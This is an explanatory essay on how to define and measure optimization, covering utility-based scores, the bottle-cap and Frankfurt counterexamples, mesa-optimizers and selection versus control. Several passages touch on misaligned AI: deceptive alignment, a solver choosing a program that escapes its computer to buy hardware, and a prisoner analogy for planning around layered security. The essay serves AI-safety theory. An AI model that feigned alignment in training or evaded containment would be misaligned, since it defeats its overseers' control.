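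For such cases, Yudkowsky suggested in *Measuring Optimization Power* that an observer who knows the utility function and the likely consequences of each plan could rank plans by expected utility and ask how improbably good the chosen plan is among all plans. This correctly ranks the certain 3 above the coin toss. But the score still depends only on a ranking of plans, so it can't distinguish a plan that is slightly better than its rivals from one that is vastly better.

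### Seven conditions and what they leave

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted a measure that uses the utilities themselves. They had in mind Claude Shannon's theory of information, which turned a vague word into a quantity with a standard unit. In August 2023 they listed the conditions that a score for optimization should meet:

1. Small changes in the probabilities or utilities produce only small changes in the score.
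2. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't change the score.
3. Adding the same number to every utility doesn't change it either.
4. The score is zero when expected utility is the same as under the default distribution.
5. Higher expected utility always means a higher score.
6. If a system follows one plan with some probability and another plan otherwise, its score is the average of the two plans' scores, weighted by those probabilities.
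7. The measure is interesting and not weird.

The last condition is informal. Here "interesting" means that we should learn something from the measure that's hard to see by looking at expected utility directly.

They then proved that the first six conditions leave almost nothing except expected utility. The proof starts from condition 6. If the score of a mixture is always the average of the scores of its parts, then each outcome must have a score of its own, and a system's score is the average over the outcomes it might produce. A number for each outcome, averaged by probability, is already a utility function in form. Condition 5 says that this new utility function ranks every gamble just as the original does. A standard theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern says that two utility functions that agree on all gambles can differ only by a shift and a positive scale. So the new function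 is the old one, shifted and rescaled, and condition 4 fixes the shift by making the default average zero. What remains is

$$\text{OP} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_a[u] - \mathbb{E}_p[u]}{c(p,u)}$$

where the numerator is the expected utility that the system achieves minus the expected utility under the default distribution p. The scale c is positive and may depend on the default and the utility function, but not on what the system does. (Strictly, the list has to exclude a utility function that rates all outcomes equally. Shrinking any other utility function towards that one never changes the score, by condition 2, so condition 1 would force every score to be zero.)

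The two researchers call this moderately strong evidence that no measure can meet all seven conditions. It isn't a proof, because a clever choice of scale might still be interesting. Commenters suggested one natural candidate, the number of standard deviations by which the system improves on the default. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how spread out values are, scales with the utilities, so conditions 2 and 3 hold. In the example with utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the certain 3 scores 0.39 and the coin toss scores −0.20. These scores are usable, but they are still expected utility in different units.

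Some of the conditions are open to doubt. A commenter imagined someone who wants as much income as possible and can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. The job pays more, so it scores higher under condition 5, although the robbery may be much harder. One response was that we might want to give credit only for useful optimization. This is the disagreement about difficulty from the last section, and under these conditions the more desirable result scores higher even if it is easier to achieve.

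### Attempts to put utilities in

Altair had tried to use utilities in 2012. He imagined expected utility changing over time and wanted a positive score whenever it was rising. He also wanted a constant score to mean exponential growth, since optimizers that improve themselves should get better and better returns. Dividing the rate of change by the current expected utility nearly works, but if expected utility is negative and falling, the two minus signs cancel and the score comes out positive. He therefore divided by its absolute value:

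$$\text{OP} = \frac{\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[u]}{\left|\mathbb{E}[u]\right|}$$

If expected utility is 100 and rising by 5 a second, the score is 0.05. Adding 900 to every utility leaves the preferences unchanged but lowers the score to 0.005. Altair defended the score by suggesting that utility might have a natural zero, the point at which a system has no resources left and can't do anything. That would be an extra assumption, since the usual theory of utility has no such zero.

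MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried to weight outcomes by utility while keeping Yudkowsky's formula. They measure each outcome's utility from the worst one, then calculate what fraction of the default's expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. With utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the best outcome contributes 4/7 of that expected utility and scores 0.81 bits. The middle outcome scores 0 bits, because it and the best outcome together contribute all of it. So the coin toss still scores higher than the certain 3, with 0.40 bits compared to 0.

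The weighted measure also changes when an impossible outcome is added to the list, so it isn't much use. Adding an outcome with a utility of −1,000 and a probability of zero raises the middle outcome's score from 0 to 0.58 bits and the best outcome's from 0.81 to 1.58. With a utility that low on the list, the differences between 0, 3 and 4 hardly affect the score, and the formula becomes nearly the same as Yudkowsky's. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel say the opposite, that a bad enough addition can make the score as low as you like.

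Wentworth approached the problem through data compression. An efficient code gives common things short descriptions, as Morse code does by using a single dot for the letter "e". If a builder uses a code designed for a world where there is probably a house on the plot, a finished house has a short description and a pile of lumber has a long one. Building the house therefore shortens the description of the world. Wentworth showed that any utility function on a finite set of outcomes corresponds to a code like this. If each outcome has a probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility, each extra point of utility makes its description exactly one bit shorter. Maximizing expected utility is then the same as minimizing the expected length of the description.

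He also split that length into two parts. One is the entropy of the world, which measures how unpredictable it is. The other is the KL divergence between the actual distribution of outcomes and the one the code assumes, which measures how far apart the two are. An agent that maximizes utility can therefore be seen as making the world more predictable and more like a particular model.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel show that the bits here are just units of utility, so they don't measure optimization independently of the utility scale. In the running example, the certain 3 has a description one bit shorter on average than the coin toss, because its expected utility is one point higher. If the utilities are 0, 6 and 8 instead, which express the same preferences, the difference becomes two bits. Wentworth's equivalence still holds, and he wanted better foundations for the theory of agents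 rather than a way to score optimization. One commenter thought the scale might be meaningful if real systems choose better options more often without always choosing the best. Gietelink Oldenziel's project would then need an explanation of where that scale comes from, which nobody in the discussion had.

### The least disturbance that would do as well

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the foundations of agency, suggested giving up condition 6. His measure starts with how much a system disturbs the world, whatever its goal. The score is the smallest disturbance of the default distribution that would have achieved at least the same expected utility. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel use KL divergence as the measure of disturbance:

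$$\text{OP} = \min_{q\,:\,\mathbb{E}_q[u]\,\ge\,\mathbb{E}_a[u]} D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

where q ranges over all the distributions that would do at least as well as the system did.

With only two outcomes, the least disturbance is easy to find. Suppose each is equally likely by default and a system raises the chance of the better one to 3/4. No smaller change would make the better outcome as likely, so Garrabrant's measure gives ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¾) + ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¼), which is −0.29 + 0.50, or 0.21 bits. It gives zero if the default is unchanged. Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over outcomes, gives 0.5 bits before the change and 0.75 after it.

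The example with three outcomes shows why the score uses a minimum. A system that guarantees the middle outcome has changed the world drastically, since the other two can no longer happen. But shifting the odds of the worst, middle and best outcomes from a third each to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 would give the same expected utility of 3, with a disturbance of only 0.14 bits. The system gets credit for only 0.14 bits because the rest of the disturbance wasn't needed to reach that expected utility. When a system lowers expected utility, the score is negative, and its size is the least disturbance that would bring expected utility back up to the default level.

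| Measure | Certain 3 | Default | Coin toss between 0 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 3 | 2.33 | 2 |
| Yudkowsky's bits, averaged | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Utility-weighted bits | 0 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Standard deviations above the default | 0.39 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Garrabrant's bits | 0.14 | 0 | −0.02 |

The drawback of giving up condition 6 is that single outcomes no longer have scores that add up to the total score. In the two-outcome case, a system that leaves the default alone half the time and raises the chance to 3/4 the other half scores about 0.05 bits, whereas averaging the scores for the two halves would give 0.10.

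Another oddity is that raising the chance of the better outcome to 99% scores 2.3 bits, 99.9% scores about 4, and certainty scores infinity, even though there are only two outcomes. Swapping p and q in the KL divergence removes the problem. Certainty then scores exactly 1 bit, as it does under Yudkowsky's measure, and raising the chance to 3/4 scores 0.19. The swapped version looks like the better choice. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel note that other measures of disturbance are possible, and they left open how scores should combine over a series of events. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) later addressed the related question of how far a system's behaviour is directed at a goal.

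### Does optimization need utilities at all?

Altair now thinks the search for a utility-based measure is a mistake. In his view, optimization is just a system's state moving up an ordering, and only agents need utilities, because agents choose between actions with uncertain results. In his example, five states run from A, the worst, to E, the best. An agent in state C can take a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, or a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. The ordering alone doesn't determine which gamble is better. If the states are worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both gambles average 2.4, so the choice depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between the states.

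Altair argues that gradient descent never faces such a choice, because it only follows the slope downhill. Natural selection doesn't either, since mutations appear at random and some organisms die. He admits that someone might find a way to describe both as maximizing expected utility, but says he has never needed the idea to understand optimization. *Order-theoretic optimization* makes a similar case for orderings, on the grounds that a definition with fewer parts makes it easier to prove theorems about many kinds of system.

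One commenter doubted that the line between optimization and agents falls there. They suggested that a ball rolling down a hill might get stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one and ten times as often as in a small one, and that those frequencies could serve as weights on the outcomes. They acknowledged that it would be circular to derive the weights from the ball's behaviour and then use them to score the ball. Altair replied that he had been working with deterministic systems, which follow a single path, so frequencies don't apply.

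Altair's position holds up well for a single result, because an observer can say how far up an ordering a system got without knowing how much better each step was. It is harder to maintain for a system whose results vary, because an average needs a number for each outcome. Averaging Yudkowsky's bits still uses such numbers, but they come from how rare the outcomes are by default instead of from the system's goal. In the example with utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the outcomes get 0, 0.58 and 1.58 bits. The coin toss gets a higher average because the largest gap in bits is between the middle and best outcomes, where the utility gap is smallest.

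## Must an optimizer search internally?

A bottle cap does very well on any measure that compares a system's results with what would have happened without it. If an open bottle keeps its water through a day in a backpack one time in a thousand, and a capped bottle always does, the cap scores about 10 bits. Filan used the cap in 2018 to argue against definitions that say a system optimizes for a goal to the extent that the goal is achieved much better than it would be if the system were missing or behaved randomly. The cap easily meets such a definition, even though it never compares one way of holding water with another.

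A defender of the test can answer that the cap needn't count as an optimizer, because "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description of it than "an optimizer for keeping water in". Filan was uncomfortable with this answer because he thought that programs that optimize badly, in complicated ways anyone can predict from the code, should still count as optimizers. He therefore added the example of his own liver, which has no simple description. Without it he would be dead and earn nothing, and given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to think of anything a liver could do that would make him much richer, so under the test it counts as an optimizer of his bank balance.

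Commenters tried to repair the test. One suggested that it detects things "downstream" from an optimizer, such as a cap that somebody designed. Filan replied that the Earth's crust would then be downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns, since there would be no hotels without the crust. Another commenter noted that the liver affects income only by keeping its owner healthy, so health is the better candidate for its goal. But the most exact candidate is a full list of the liver's physical effects, and the commenter needed a penalty for complicated goals to rule that out. What counts as complicated depends on who is looking, because a doctor finds "breaks down toxins" as simple as other people find "keeps him healthy".

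Filan later found the converse case, an optimizer that fails the test. *Frankfurt cases*, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, are stories about people who seem responsible for an act although they could not have avoided it. In one, Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so. Unknown to her, a chip in her brain would have forced her to shoot if she had decided against it. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines playing Go, working out what each move would lead to and choosing moves that make a win more likely. The Go master Shin Jinseo stands unnoticed behind him and will take over if Filan vanishes or starts playing badly. If Filan would win 70% of such games and Shin 99%, removing Filan improves his side's chances, so the test would imply that he is not optimizing to win and might even be optimizing to lose.

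One commenter replied that if Filan only wanted his side to win, failing to hand over to Shin was a shortcoming. If he wanted to win by himself, the test gives the right answer once it uses that goal. But the commenter still saw a problem, because Filan doesn't know Shin is there. A person might press a button every day because all the evidence indicates that it creates beautiful paintings, when it actually destroys them. If we judge by results, that person's goal is to destroy paintings. To avoid this conclusion, an observer has to consider what the person believes, either by assuming that everyone starts with the same beliefs or by finding out what is in this person's head. So a test that compares what happens with and without a system can't easily avoid some account of what is inside the system.

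### What the search definition requires

Hubinger and colleagues avoid both kinds of counterexample by ignoring results. They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of candidates, such as outputs, plans or policies, for ones that do well on an objective function that it explicitly represents. Filan at the Go board qualifies because of how he picks his moves, regardless of who is standing behind him. The cap doesn't qualify because its designer did the searching for a good shape.

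The search space is the set of candidates. Deep Blue searched through sequences of chess moves, and gradient descent searches through settings of a model's weights. A search doesn't have to list its candidates in advance or visit them all. Gradient descent, for example, visits only a tiny fraction of the possible settings.

A search also has to score candidates and choose among them by score. A thermostat has two options, heating on and heating off, but it compares the temperature with a setting and never scores one option against the other. An image classifier is a less clear case. It may compute a number for each of a thousand labels and output the label with the highest number. Taken literally, that is a search through a thousand outputs for the best one. Hubinger and colleagues hold that classifiers do not generally optimize. The natural reason is that nearly all the computation goes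 into producing the numbers, and picking the largest is trivial. But their definition doesn't specify how much of the computation the search must account for.

Without some restriction, everything would count as an optimizer, because any object, even a brick, trivially maximizes the function that gives 1 to exactly what the object does and 0 to everything else. Requiring an explicit objective excludes such cases. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* gives another reason for the requirement. If a network learns one bad habit in training, there is little reason to expect it to learn another that serves the same wrong end, unless it has compressed its strategies into a single objective. An explicit objective might therefore be what allows a system to pursue a wrong goal capably in many different situations. The post treats this as an argument that the requirement is useful for building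 a theory, and still considers systems without an explicit objective a danger.

Finally, the search has to happen inside the system, so whether something counts as an optimizer depends on where we draw the system's boundary. Suppose a language-model agent chooses a chess move by sending the position to a chess engine. The agent, including its tools, contains a search, but this example is no evidence that the neural network does. Someone who calls "the AI" an optimizer should therefore specify whether they mean the network or the whole agent.

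Some neural networks meet the definition by design. Hubinger and colleagues mention TreeQN, a game-playing system that computes the value of an action partly by looking ahead through a tree of predicted situations. Engineers built that tree search into the network, so TreeQN shows that a network can be an optimizer, but not how often training produces a search that nobody built in.

### One search inside another

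When training does produce such a model, there are two searches. The base optimizer searches once, over weights. The mesa-optimizer it finds then runs a search of its own every time it receives an input:

$$\theta^* \approx \arg\max_{\theta}\, O_{\text{base}}(f_\theta), \qquad f_{\theta^*}(x) \approx \arg\max_{a}\, O_{\text{mesa}}(a, x)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with weights θ, x is the input, a ranges over the outputs or plans the model considers, and "arg max" means the option with the highest score. The equalities are approximate because neither search is sure to find the best option. $O_{\text{base}}$ is the base objective, the score that training uses, and $O_{\text{mesa}}$ is the mesa-objective. The base objective doesn't appear on the right-hand side because, once training is over, it influences what the model does only through the weights it helped to select.

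Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two problems. Outer alignment means making the base objective match what the programmers want, and inner alignment means making the mesa-objective match the base objective. A developer could solve either problem without solving the other.

Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" for the whole network when it runs an optimization process, not for a small agent hidden inside it. A mesa-optimizer can arise without anyone intending it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents, contrasts mesa-optimizers with meta-optimizers, which people build to produce other optimizers. It adds that a mesa-optimizer has to simplify the original problem, because it would gain nothing by repeating the same search. In the maze example, training can compare scores over thousands of runs, but an agent in the middle of one maze can't. The agent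 needs a measure it can work out on the spot, such as the distance to the nearest red object, and that measure may be the wrong objective.

The mesa-objective also differs from the behavioural objective, which is the goal an outsider would infer from watching the system. The formal definition of the behavioural objective uses inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a reward that would explain a system's behaviour. Only a system that searches has a mesa-objective, but every system has a behavioural objective, although a bottle cap's is trivial.

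A capable system can also behave like an optimizer without searching internally. When Filan interviewed Hubinger on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Hubinger gave the example of OpenAI Five, a team of trained agents that played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level. Their play was clearly aimed at winning, but Hubinger guessed that internally they were mostly a collection of rules of thumb, which training had kept because they helped win games, and that they didn't represent any coherent objective. He had to guess because nobody had examined the agents' internals to find out.

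These terms are still in use, though not always with the same meaning. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing groups of AI systems, describes mesa-optimization as learned models becoming internal optimizers whose objectives diverge from the training goals. Under the original definition, a mesa-optimizer's objective can agree with the base objective everywhere, in which case Hubinger and colleagues call it robustly aligned. If the term includes divergence, evidence that a network searches internally will sound like evidence that it has the wrong goal.

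### Why define an optimizer by its mechanism?

Hubinger's main reason for defining optimizers by internal search, as he explained on AXRP, was that he wanted to estimate how likely training is to produce one. Two models can behave identically on every training example even if one searches and the other follows rules of thumb. Their training scores are then the same, so which one training favours depends on the training method's inductive bias, which is its tendency to settle on some models, such as simpler ones, over others that score just as well. How simple a model is depends on how it works. A researcher who knows only that a model would be "well described as an optimizer" therefore can't tell how simple it is, or whether training would tend to find it.

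Filan objected that gradient descent selects mostly for behaviour, and that people understand very little about the insides of neural networks. It might therefore be easier to predict that training will produce models that behave as if they optimize the loss. Hubinger agreed that training works this way, and considered that a problem in itself. But the prediction covers only situations like those in training, where models with different objectives can behave the same, as with the red doors.

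This is a good argument for looking inside models, but it doesn't by itself show that we should look for search. A rule of thumb can also lead to the wrong place, and training might select it because it is simple. Hubinger's further claim that search generalizes well needs its own evidence.

It can also be difficult to identify the objective from the mechanism. Filan described a maze program written by a bad programmer. A variable named "my_utility" holds the length of a path, and a function named "my_maximizer" minimizes whatever it receives. Anyone who reads only the names will conclude that the program favors long paths, but it finds the shortest one. Hubinger answered that the real objective is the negative of the variable, and that a tool showing researchers the names without the workings could badly mislead them.

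Filan objected that real optimizers are imperfect, so if we can't trust the labels and go by what actually gets optimized, the mesa-objective might turn out to be the behavioural objective under another name. Hubinger replied that he wanted a good description of the mechanism, and that he applied the term only to models with a fairly coherent search and objective. That works for clear cases, but a program that usually stops one corridor short of the exit might have either the right objective and a faulty search, or a sound search and a slightly odd objective. To choose between these, we need a standard for what makes one description of a mechanism better than another, and the definition doesn't supply one. In a later review of his bottle-cap post, Filan wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet found a definition that would let people check a program for optimization without running it.

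### Are humans optimizers?

Humans are the standard example of a mesa-optimizer, but Matthew Barnett argued in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* that they don't meet the definition. People spend most of their time walking around, finding food, talking and doing their jobs, and little of this involves an explicit search. When a brain does make a decision, Barnett said, it usually considers three or four options at most, so the main work is coming up with them. He also doubted that the brain compares those options against an explicit objective, meaning one that someone could easily extract. He predicted that extracting a consistent objective from a human brain would be very hard.

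He compared this with a small network that learns to play a game with keys and chests. The network follows the wall until a key is in sight, then moves towards the key. It applies this simple rule in one pass from input to output, and its only selection is to take the action with the highest output value. An observer might wrongly think that it searches for routes and ranks them by how many keys they yield.

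Several people replied that humans do search some of the time. One argued that the September 11 attackers must have compared plans against a goal, and another gave the example of people trying to get out of debt. Barnett accepted that someone who lists possible actions in a spreadsheet and picks the cheapest would count as searching, but he said he was writing about typical human action, which isn't like that.

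A commenter answered with an analogy about three prisoners. Alice thinks only about escape. Carol would walk out through an open door but never plans to escape. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour working on his escape. As a person, Bob resembles Carol, but a prison architect should treat him like Alice. If the prison has five layers of security and each fails one time in ten, Carol will get out by chance about once in 100,000 opportunities. Bob, however, is looking for a plan that gets past all five layers at once. On this view, a system should count as an optimizer if explicit optimization explains even a modest part of what it does.

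Hubinger's answer on AXRP was close to this. Comparing alternatives before every muscle movement would take too much computation, so people rely on rules of thumb, but they may use careful planning to revise those rules. He concluded that humans are mesa-optimizers, though "relatively non-central" ones. Filan then asked whether somebody who plans to play Go, and then plans moves during the game, is a mesa-mesa-optimizer. Hubinger thought not, because the same machinery probably does both. To qualify, a person would have to search internally through different ways of optimizing and select one.

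The replies deal well with the claim that humans don't search, but less well with the claim that they have no explicit objective. One commenter asked why an objective stored in the connections of a neural network shouldn't count as explicit, and Barnett answered that nobody could easily read it. This matters if researchers plan to find a network's objective in its weights and check it, because the plan could work for a system like Alice but fail for one like Bob, whose escape planning is mixed up with everything else he does. In the same discussion, one of the paper's authors was willing to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimizers, but kept the separate claim that an agent's goals can differ from whatever its training rewarded. That claim doesn't depend on how the agent represents its goals.

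### Natural selection and the missing objective

The word "explicitly" is also hard to apply to natural selection, which Hubinger and colleagues treat as a base optimizer. In *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes*, Fowler says that a programmer can point to the loss function in a training run, whereas nothing in nature contains a formula for fitness. What selection favours can also change with the population. Fowler gives the example of side-blotched lizards, whose throat colours become common and rare in a repeating cycle. A process that always climbs the same fixed function can't cycle like this, because every step takes it higher than where it started.

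A commenter challenged the argument from cycles with the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its opponent improved whenever it did, so the best way to play kept changing, and nothing in the set-up guaranteed that training wouldn't go in circles. Fowler agreed that AlphaZero's training should count as optimization on any reasonable definition, and lost much of his confidence in his original case.

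On the missing objective, the same commenter thought that the requirement itself was the problem, and gave a line of code that carries out this update:

$$y \leftarrow y\left(1.5 - \frac{x y^2}{2}\right)$$

From a reasonable starting guess, repeating the update brings y closer to 1/√x. For x = 4 the answer is 0.5, and a first guess of 0.4 becomes 0.472, then about 0.498, then 0.49998. The program reduces the gap between x and 1/y² without computing that gap. Similarly, hardware could make the same weight updates as an ordinary training run without calculating the loss. The resulting model would be the same, so it's hard to see why only the ordinary run should count as optimization.

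The commenter suspected that Hubinger and colleagues had wanted to exclude rocks, and suggested a looser condition that would still exclude them: a person should be able to work out the objective fairly easily from how the process operates, without having to run the whole process. The square-root program meets this condition, and natural selection probably does too, since biologists can explain from its mechanism why it favours genes that get themselves copied. Fowler remained fairly confident that the explicit-objective clause needs changing. The looser condition is an improvement, but "fairly easily" depends on who is trying to work out the objective and what tools they have. An objective encoded in billions of weights might fail the condition today and meet it once researchers have better tools, even if the network stays the same.

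### Whose objective does gradient descent have?

Gradient descent has the reverse problem. A training run has an explicit objective only because a programmer supplies one, and the same code will lower any loss it is given. This came up in an online dispute about whether GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, is a mesa-optimizer. One side argued that a mesa-optimizer needs a lasting objective of its own, whereas GPT-4 works on whatever task it is given in the prompt. The other side replied that by this standard gradient descent wouldn't be an optimizer either, though the search definition is obviously meant to include it.

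The answer to this was to treat gradient descent as a function with two inputs, a model to improve and an objective to improve it by. Gradient descent has no objective until someone supplies one, as happens in any actual training run, and "the base optimizer" refers to gradient descent with that objective fixed. On this account, GPT-4 resembles gradient descent before an objective is supplied. Those who considered GPT-4 an optimizer pointed out that humans also work on different things at different times, and sometimes on nothing in particular. They argued that a system is an optimizer whenever it is searching for ways to meet an objective.

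The two sides disagree less about language-model agents than they seem to. The prompt supplies the objective for the length of a task, so an agent that spends a week on one assignment has a fixed objective for that week, if it searches at all. It may or may not also have an objective that persists from one assignment to the next. A mesa-objective in the original sense would persist, because it comes from the weights and not from the prompt.

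Another argument is that an optimizer's objective has to be replaceable. Suppose part of a network can compute the improvement step for only one loss. It behaves as gradient descent would on that loss, but someone could equally describe it as a fixed function that happens to have this effect. If having such an effect is enough to make something an optimizer, the critic said, every program is one, because every program maximizes something. The square-root program would fail the replaceability requirement, though it passes the looser condition.

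Replaceability isn't easy to define either. Researchers might redirect a network by changing one number or half its weights, and at some point they have built a new mechanism instead of giving the old one a new target. Nobody in the discussion proposed a sharp boundary. Requiring the objective to be replaceable is at least compatible with requiring it to be fixed, since in ordinary training the loss stays the same throughout a run and the programmer can change it before the next.

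### Searching without steering

A system can meet every part of the search definition without aiming to change the world around it. Skalse makes this point in *Two Senses of "Optimizer"* by distinguishing between solving a problem and pushing the environment in a direction. Demski equated this with his own distinction between selection and control. Skalse proposed keeping "consequentialist" or "goal-directed" for systems that push their environment.

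A later critic used the same distinction against Hubinger and colleagues, arguing that their examples of internal search are mostly searches through plans of action, which makes internal search seem dangerous in itself. But people safely use search algorithms all the time, for example to predict protein structures. Halfway through computing an answer, a language model could run a small search that minimizes (x² − 2)², finds the square root of 2 and stops. The objective of that search would not show what the model as a whole is working towards. The criticism applies to the examples but less well to the paper's argument, because Hubinger and colleagues were particularly concerned about optimizers whose objectives and search procedures extend to the real world.

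One reply to Skalse was that a pure solver can still have the wrong objective. Every search has some objective, so a model may become very good at solving a problem slightly different from the one its programmers intended. Steering probably matters more for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue another goal later. The same reply suggested using "agent" for an optimizer that searches over its own actions. One commenter doubted that this captured the difference, since a solver whose candidates are actions might still only solve a formal problem.

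A solver for logical formulas, for example, ordinarily looks for settings of true and false that satisfy a formula about, say, a timetable. Suppose someone could encode how the world works in the formula and have the solver find actions that lead to a chosen result. The algorithm would be the same, but its output would be a plan for changing the world. If other software carries out the plan, the combined system steers the world toward that result. The commenter who raised this example was inclined to still call it a solver if it only prints the plan.

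Another commenter described how a solver might begin to steer without anyone connecting it to the world. Suppose it searches for the program that will answer a question fastest, and predicts each program's speed from everything that would happen if the program ran. One candidate might make the computer's circuits emit radio signals, reach the internet through a nearby router and order better hardware. If the solver correctly predicts that this program would finish first, it will choose it. The commenter suggested preventing this by estimating speed with a fixed formula that counts computing steps and ignores physical effects. Both versions search internally for a fast program, but buying hardware improves a program's score only in the version that takes the outside world into account.

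## Is searching through options the same as steering events?

Under the search definition, a program that solves timetables and affects nothing outside its own memory is an optimizer, but a heat-seeking missile may not be. Demski (2019) argued in *Selection vs Control* that people use "optimizer" for two kinds of process and make mistakes by confusing them. He was responding to Hubinger and colleagues, whose definition covers only the kind he calls selection.

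A selection process can try many options before settling on one. Demski's standard case is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly builds an option, such as a set of weights for a neural network, and gets a score for it before giving a final answer. Trying a bad option doesn't make the others worse, and only the final answer counts.

A control process acts within a single run of events. A guided missile, for example, reads its sensors and adjusts its course, and it can't repeat the approach if it turns the wrong way. Each adjustment affects the result and which adjustments remain possible.

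This helps explain why Yudkowsky's bits are easy to calculate for some systems and hard for others. With a selection process, an observer can take the options and scores from the program and compare the program's answer with a random option. A controller, such as the friend driving to the airport or the robot tidying a room, takes only one path. The observer must therefore choose a default distribution over paths the controller didn't take, and often guess the target too.

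### From the thermostat to the chess program

Demski compared several systems to ask when a powerful controller becomes an agent. A bottle cap has no meaningful sensors or moving parts, so it barely counts as a controller, though a commenter later objected that a cap does push back harder as the pressure inside rises, until it breaks. A thermostat is a simple controller that stores its target temperature, but a controller doesn't have to store its target. If many sensors and corrections interact, there may be no single place in the system that represents the target.

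Demski thinks plants are like this. A plant achieves complicated things in a complicated environment and is much more powerful than a thermostat. But nothing in it looks like a stored goal, so the search definition puts it in the same category as the bottle cap.

The missile is a harder case because it can have a world model. Suppose its computer estimates the target's position and speed, predicts where the target will be, and puts the prediction into a formula that gives the steering command. The computer represents the target and what would count as hitting it. But it generates only one command, and the search definition requires comparing candidates, so this missile has no goal in the sense of a mesa-objective. Demski wasn't sure that real missiles work this way, but the argument only needs such a missile to be possible.

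A chess program both searches through options and steers events. It can't take back a move in a real game, so playing the game is a control problem. It solves this problem by selection, examining a great many moves before making one. Demski considers this the best way we know to build a very powerful controller. He agrees that such a program is clearly agent-like, but thinks systems become agent-like before that stage.

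One of Hubinger's co-authors welcomed the distinction. The co-author said their paper had concentrated on selection because a selector seems more likely than a controller to keep pursuing its objective in unfamiliar situations, but had little confidence in this argument. The co-author also said the team had tried and failed to find a good distinction based on behaviour alone.

Demski replied that missile-like controllers might be simple enough for training to find. A safeguard that denied models the computing power for an internal search would also miss them, because they don't need that power. The co-author doubted that such controllers could handle hard tasks, and would be somewhat surprised if fixed formulas were enough for a missile that had to choose a good target for itself and evade countermeasures. Neither had evidence about how complicated a task has to be before a controller needs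 search.

### Selection inside control, and control inside selection

A controller that contains a search has two scores, which can differ. Suppose a navigation program compares 1,024 routes on its map and picks the fastest. It scores 10 bits as a selector. But the map is out of date and a bridge on the chosen route is closed, so half of the routes would in reality have been at least as fast, and the program scores only 1 bit as a controller. Demski thinks that mixing up the two scores confuses a model of the world with the world itself.

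Selection can also produce a controller. Engineers may train a network to control a robot by running a huge number of attempts in a physics simulation, where a fall does no damage. Natural selection does something similar with real organisms.

A search can even contain a controller, because the search program has to choose which option to test next and can't get back the computing time it spends on a poor choice. When each test takes a long time, it may be worth planning a sequence of tests to learn as much as possible from them, as some methods in Bayesian optimization do. Demski says the planning usually takes more time than it saves.

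Demski tried several ways of defining the difference between selection and control exactly, and found a counterexample to each. One was that selection has accurate feedback about each option and control doesn't. But stochastic gradient descent is selection with noisy feedback, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. Another was that in selection, earlier choices don't affect how good later ones are. That is also true for a gambler facing a row of slot machines with fixed, unknown odds, since no pull changes the odds of the next. Yet Demski regards this as control, because the gambler keeps the winnings and losses from every pull.

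The best candidate for a distinction between selection and control was that only the end result matters in selection, while every result along the way matters in control. Natural selection is a problem for this distinction because it has no final output, yet Demski considers it obviously a selection process. A commenter thought natural selection was the wrong example, since it can only modify organisms that already exist, and how well a gene does depends on what evolved before it.

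By the end of the post, Demski was inclined to think that selection and control might be two kinds of analysis. We can look inside a system for options and scores, or look from outside at how well its single run of events turns out. This view is easier to defend than sorting systems into two types, because nobody has to decide which type natural selection is, and a chess program can be analysed both ways.

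Demski had suggested that control is what remains when search takes too much computation. A commenter thought the reverse, that people search only when they haven't worked out what to do. The commenter's example was heating a hot tub from 60°F to 102°F. You could simulate many schedules for switching the heater on and off, but none would beat leaving it on until the water is warm. Demski answered with chess, where the rules are completely known, nothing is hidden or random, and search is at its most useful. The commenter is right about the hot tub, but you can know exactly how a system works without having a formula for the best action.

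### Searching the world or a map of it

Wentworth thinks it is more useful to ask where the options are. Suppose someone has a pile of rocks and wants the heaviest one that doesn't outweigh a reference weight. They could compare each rock with the reference weight on a balance, discard any that are heavier, and keep the heaviest of the rest. Wentworth calls this searching the territory. They could instead search a map by weighing every rock once, entering the weights in a spreadsheet, running the same algorithm on the numbers, and then finding the winning rock.

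Making a map takes work, but people can make one before they know what it's for and then use it repeatedly. The spreadsheet could also identify the lightest rock, or a group of rocks that together weigh ten kilograms. Wentworth suggests that this flexibility is why a system that searches a map seems more powerful than a thermostat. But the spreadsheet can go wrong in more ways than the balance method, which depends only on the balance. The scale may drift, or somebody may lose track of which rock is which. The weights are also no help if the next task is to find the prettiest rock.

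Natural selection shows how this differs from Demski's distinction. Demski calls it selection because it tries out many organisms, but it tries them out in the world rather than in a model of it.

One objection was that searching and steering differ only in where the information is stored, since a spreadsheet is also a physical thing. That is true, but the location matters in practice, because a chess program can lose its queen a thousand times in its internal search without losing it on the board.

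### Computing an answer or learning to produce one

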